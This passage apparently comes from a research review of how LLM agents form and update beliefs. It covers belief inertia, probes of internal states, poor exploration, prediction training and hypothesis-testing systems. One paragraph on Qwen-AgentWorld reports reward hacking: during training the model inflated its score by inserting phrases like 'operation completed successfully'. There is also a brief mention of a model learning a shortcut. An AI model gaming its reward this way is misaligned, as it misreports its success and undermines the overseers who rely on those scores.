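Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Isn't Believing* that ignoring an observation was the most common problem in agents' failed attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation. For example, an agent looking for a knife sees one on the countertop, then writes that it still needs to find a knife and searches somewhere else. The problem occurred both in agents that had only received instructions and in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

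To find out what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history $h$, such as whether the key is currently in the box. They compared the scores $\ell$ that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and subtracted the same difference for the question without any history:

$$\left[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h)\right] - \left[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing)\right].$$

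The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer yes or no to that question. A positive result means the history shifted the model towards "yes".

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation, and checked its belief at three points. Before the action that led to the observation, the agent had no clear belief. After acting but before seeing the result, it had a strong false belief. Seeing the result moved the belief slightly toward the truth, but not enough to correct it. The agent had formed an expectation about its own action and kept it when the observation contradicted it, which the researchers call belief inertia.

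A long history could have made the agents overlook the observation, so the researchers cut the history to the last two turns. The agents still ignored the observation in 95% of cases. The researchers had chosen cases where agents had already ignored the observation, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore observations in general. When the researchers added a true description of the environment to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded much more often. This suggests that the agents could have acted well if they had taken in the observation.

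The researchers' remedy is to make the agent write down three things after each action: what it expected, whether the observation matches, and a corrected description of the situation. This description replaces most of the history. The method raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning, from 70.8% to 79.1% in unfamiliar households and from 52.8% to 70.8% on unfamiliar science tasks. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model from late 2025, received the method only as instructions. Its success rate in unfamiliar households rose from 47.6% to 49.8%, or about three tasks out of 134.

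Much of the benefit may come from the shorter history. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that summarises the history without comparing expectations with results. It scored 64.9% on the unfamiliar science tasks, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 52.8% to 70.8%. Comparing expectations with results is also weaker than testing a real prediction, because the agent writes down what it expected after the observation is in its prompt and can adjust the expectation to fit.

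### Does the agent know more than it reports?

The yes-or-no method measures what a model would answer if asked, but the model's internal states may contain more accurate information. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared models' answers with their internal states in games with hidden information, such as a three-player version of poker with 20 cards. They used Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, both from 2025, where "B" stands for billions of parameters.

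The researchers asked each model about a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, and also trained linear probes to read the same fact from the model's internal states. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was a word-guessing game, where the researchers couldn't use their usual kind of probe.

This comparison favours the probes, because the researchers fitted them to the true answers, while the models had no training in reporting the information they held. A probe can also compute part of the answer. To check for this, the researchers trained equally simple predictors on the information in the prompt. These did almost as well as the probes at estimating how often an opponent would choose each move, a task close to counting past moves. But they were near chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the models' internal states must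 have contained the results of some further processing.

The internal beliefs had faults too: they gave too much weight to the first and most recent observations, and in long games they drifted away from the beliefs that follow from Bayes' rule. Even so, Sobotka and colleagues estimate that the models would have done better in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best action given these beliefs.

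An agent that says it still needs a knife may therefore have an internal state that records where the knife is. Training on human ratings can create a gap between what a model says and what it represents, but the gap here could arise without any reward for misleading people. An agent that never registered the knife has to learn to take in observations, while one that did register it has to learn to use what it already represents. The yes-or-no questions can't distinguish these cases, but a probe for the knife's location might.

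### Settling on a choice too early

Agents also have to decide what to observe. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a version of the two-option problem from the section on hidden errors. In each of 50 rounds, a model had to pass an arithmetic question to one of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt didn't give these rates, but it listed each partner's record so far and included a note that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored.

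For comparison, the researchers used an algorithm called UCB, which gives a bonus to options with few tries. In round $t$, it chooses the partner with the highest value of

$$\text{success rate so far} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{\text{number of tries}}}.$$

Suppose that in round 20 one partner has been right 9 times out of 15 and the other 2 times out of 5. Their scores are about 1.05 and 1.17, so UCB tries the second partner again, although its record is worse.

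In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) often chose one partner in nearly every round, and it was frequently the worse one. GPT-5 explored more than the other two but often settled on a partner after too few tries.

In a follow-up where the two partners succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B ended up mainly using the worse partner in half of its runs, which is no better than picking one at random at the start and keeping it. Giving the model the UCB formula reduced that share to 23%, and giving it the calculated scores reduced it to zero. The model could follow a good exploration strategy but could not reliably calculate the scores itself.

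More recent models also explore badly, even when they plan to explore. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, all released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model planned a series of experiments, for example to find the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. It chose a few combinations at a time and received the results from existing data.

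The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but most of the combinations they chose were close to ones already in the prompt. How strongly a model stated its intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare its choices were. Telling the models to explore more made no difference, but a tool that estimated the uncertainty of each option helped somewhat.

Removing the list of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from those results only through the tool, made the biggest difference. The models then explored about as much as Thompson sampling, the method from the section on hidden errors that draws a random value for each option. The change did not clearly improve their experimental results, perhaps because some of the problems reward staying close to a good combination.

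Akke and colleagues estimated these models' beliefs from their reasoning and choices, and found that the beliefs changed too much in response to new data, rather than showing inertia. A rational agent should not expect its next estimate to be higher or lower, on average, than its current one. If it gives an ingredient a 30% chance of being the best but expects the next experiment to raise that estimate on average, it should have raised it already. The models' high estimates, however, tended to fall at the next step and their low ones tended to rise, which suggests that their earlier changes had been too large.

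An agent that becomes too confident after one good result and then tests only similar options can look like one with belief inertia. The agents that ignored the knife were different because they had already received the observation that should have changed their belief. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether stronger models would also ignore such an observation.

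### Would stronger models do better?

The evidence for self-locking comes mainly from 2024 models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the agents that benefited most from the remedy for belief inertia were even smaller. Greater general ability seems to help in some tasks but not others. Zou and colleagues also tested OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini without further training. It scored 74.7 on the medical questions, higher than any of their small models after training. But on the preference task with three attributes it scored 21.2, far below the 80.3 that Qwen2.5-7B reached with AReW. A model can use medical knowledge to make up for answers a patient doesn't give, but it can't infer much about a particular stranger's preferences from what it knows in general.

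The finding that agents explore poorly has the broadest support, since it held for models from 2023 to early 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these results may not apply to them.

### Learning to predict what happens

Training a model to predict the results of actions can make its beliefs about those results more accurate. In one experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), the Qwen team trained a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, about three billion of which are active at a time. The model received recordings of other agents, each up to and including the agent's latest action, and predicted the environment's response, such as the output of a command. The team used reinforcement learning to reward predictions that matched the real response. The model took no actions in any environment during this training.

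The researchers then let the model act, without further training.

| Task | Before prediction training | After prediction training |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a computer terminal | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Fixing faults in software | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Collecting information from the web | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Everyday digital tasks of a kind absent from the training | 53.6 | 64.9 |

In terminal-task steps where the model explicitly predicted in its reasoning what would happen, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after the training. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations on this idea. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, so it added the address to the list of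 valid recipients.

This gain came from training to predict, with no reward for completing tasks. But the experiment didn't include a model trained for the same amount on the tasks themselves, so it doesn't show that prediction works better than acting for reward. The accuracy figures are also hard to compare exactly, because each model chose when to make an explicit prediction.

A language model scored most predictions against the real response, and these scores made up 90% of the reward, so the reward was not a direct comparison with the environment. During development, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully", and the researchers had to change the scoring to prevent this.

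Reinforcement learning and prediction training can work together. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a 2026 study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which agents trained by reinforcement learning on terminal tasks also had to predict the terminal's output. Adding the prediction task roughly doubled their performance on a standard set of terminal tasks.

Acting for reward can also teach an agent to gather evidence if it has no other way to earn the reward. The Qwen team tested this by training one agent with a real search engine and another with a simulated one. The simulated engine described a fictional world, so the agent couldn't answer from memory, and the search results gave only partial answers. Over the first 60 training steps, this agent went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to 4. The agent with the real search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because the short extracts in its search results often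 contained enough information. On real web searches, the agent trained with the simulated engine scored 50.3% and the other scored 45.6%. The simulated design prevented the kind of shortcut that the medical model had learned, because the opening description of the fictional world didn't contain the answer.

### Writing down beliefs that can fail a test

The beliefs of a language-model agent can also improve while its weights stay fixed. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, published in October 2026, built a system around Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, and GPT-5.4, from 2026. Neither developer has published its model's size. The system works as follows:

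1. Before acting, the agent predicts what will happen.
2. If the result contradicts the prediction, or if the agent lacks a fact it needs for a decision, it writes a hypothesis. Each one says that under certain conditions, a certain action will have a certain result.
3. The system tests the hypothesis against later observations or through an experiment. It decides what would count for or against the hypothesis before an experiment begins.
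4. A hypothesis becomes a rule that can guide the agent only after it has passed enough separate tests in different episodes. The event that suggested it is never enough.
5. If a rule later fails, the system narrows it to the cases that the evidence still supports, suspends it or retires it.

In one household task, an agent had to cool a mug. Without the learned rules, it predicted that it could use the fridge from across the kitchen. It received a message that nothing had happened, but it never recovered within its limit of 50 decisions. The full system had learned from cooling bread and lettuce that it needed to stand at the open fridge, so it went there first and finished the task in ten decisions.

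*EvoBelief*'s learned rules raised the agent's success rate in the household from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. A rival system that simply remembered earlier actions and their results achieved much of the gain, reaching 72.4% with GPT-5.4, compared with 76.9% for *EvoBelief* with the same memory.

The difference was much larger when the environment changed without warning. In a set of puzzles, a blue key opened a door for 20 episodes and a green key for the next 20. The puzzles also had unexpected rules, such as a box that could be lifted only when the door was shut. In the two hardest versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 with *EvoBelief* solved 95% and 82% of the episodes after the change. The rival system solved none in one version and 17% in the other. When the old rule about the key failed, *EvoBelief* dropped it and started experimenting again.

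These gains depended on acting to test predictions, not on reward training or prediction training, since no weights changed. With experiments turned off in the puzzles, the important rules never got enough independent support, and the agent did no better than it had without learned rules. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-5.4 had to discover a numerical law from its own measurements and use it to set up a reactor. With the full system, it completed 10 of 12 standard versions and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three other methods completed none.

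The system also guards against self-confirming beliefs by not counting success from following a rule as new evidence for that rule. But the agent can still keep a false rule. If cooling the mug didn't require an open fridge, an agent that always opened the fridge first would succeed every time and never find out. The system runs an experiment only if the result could change a decision and no established rule answers the question, so it wouldn't try cooling the mug with the fridge closed.
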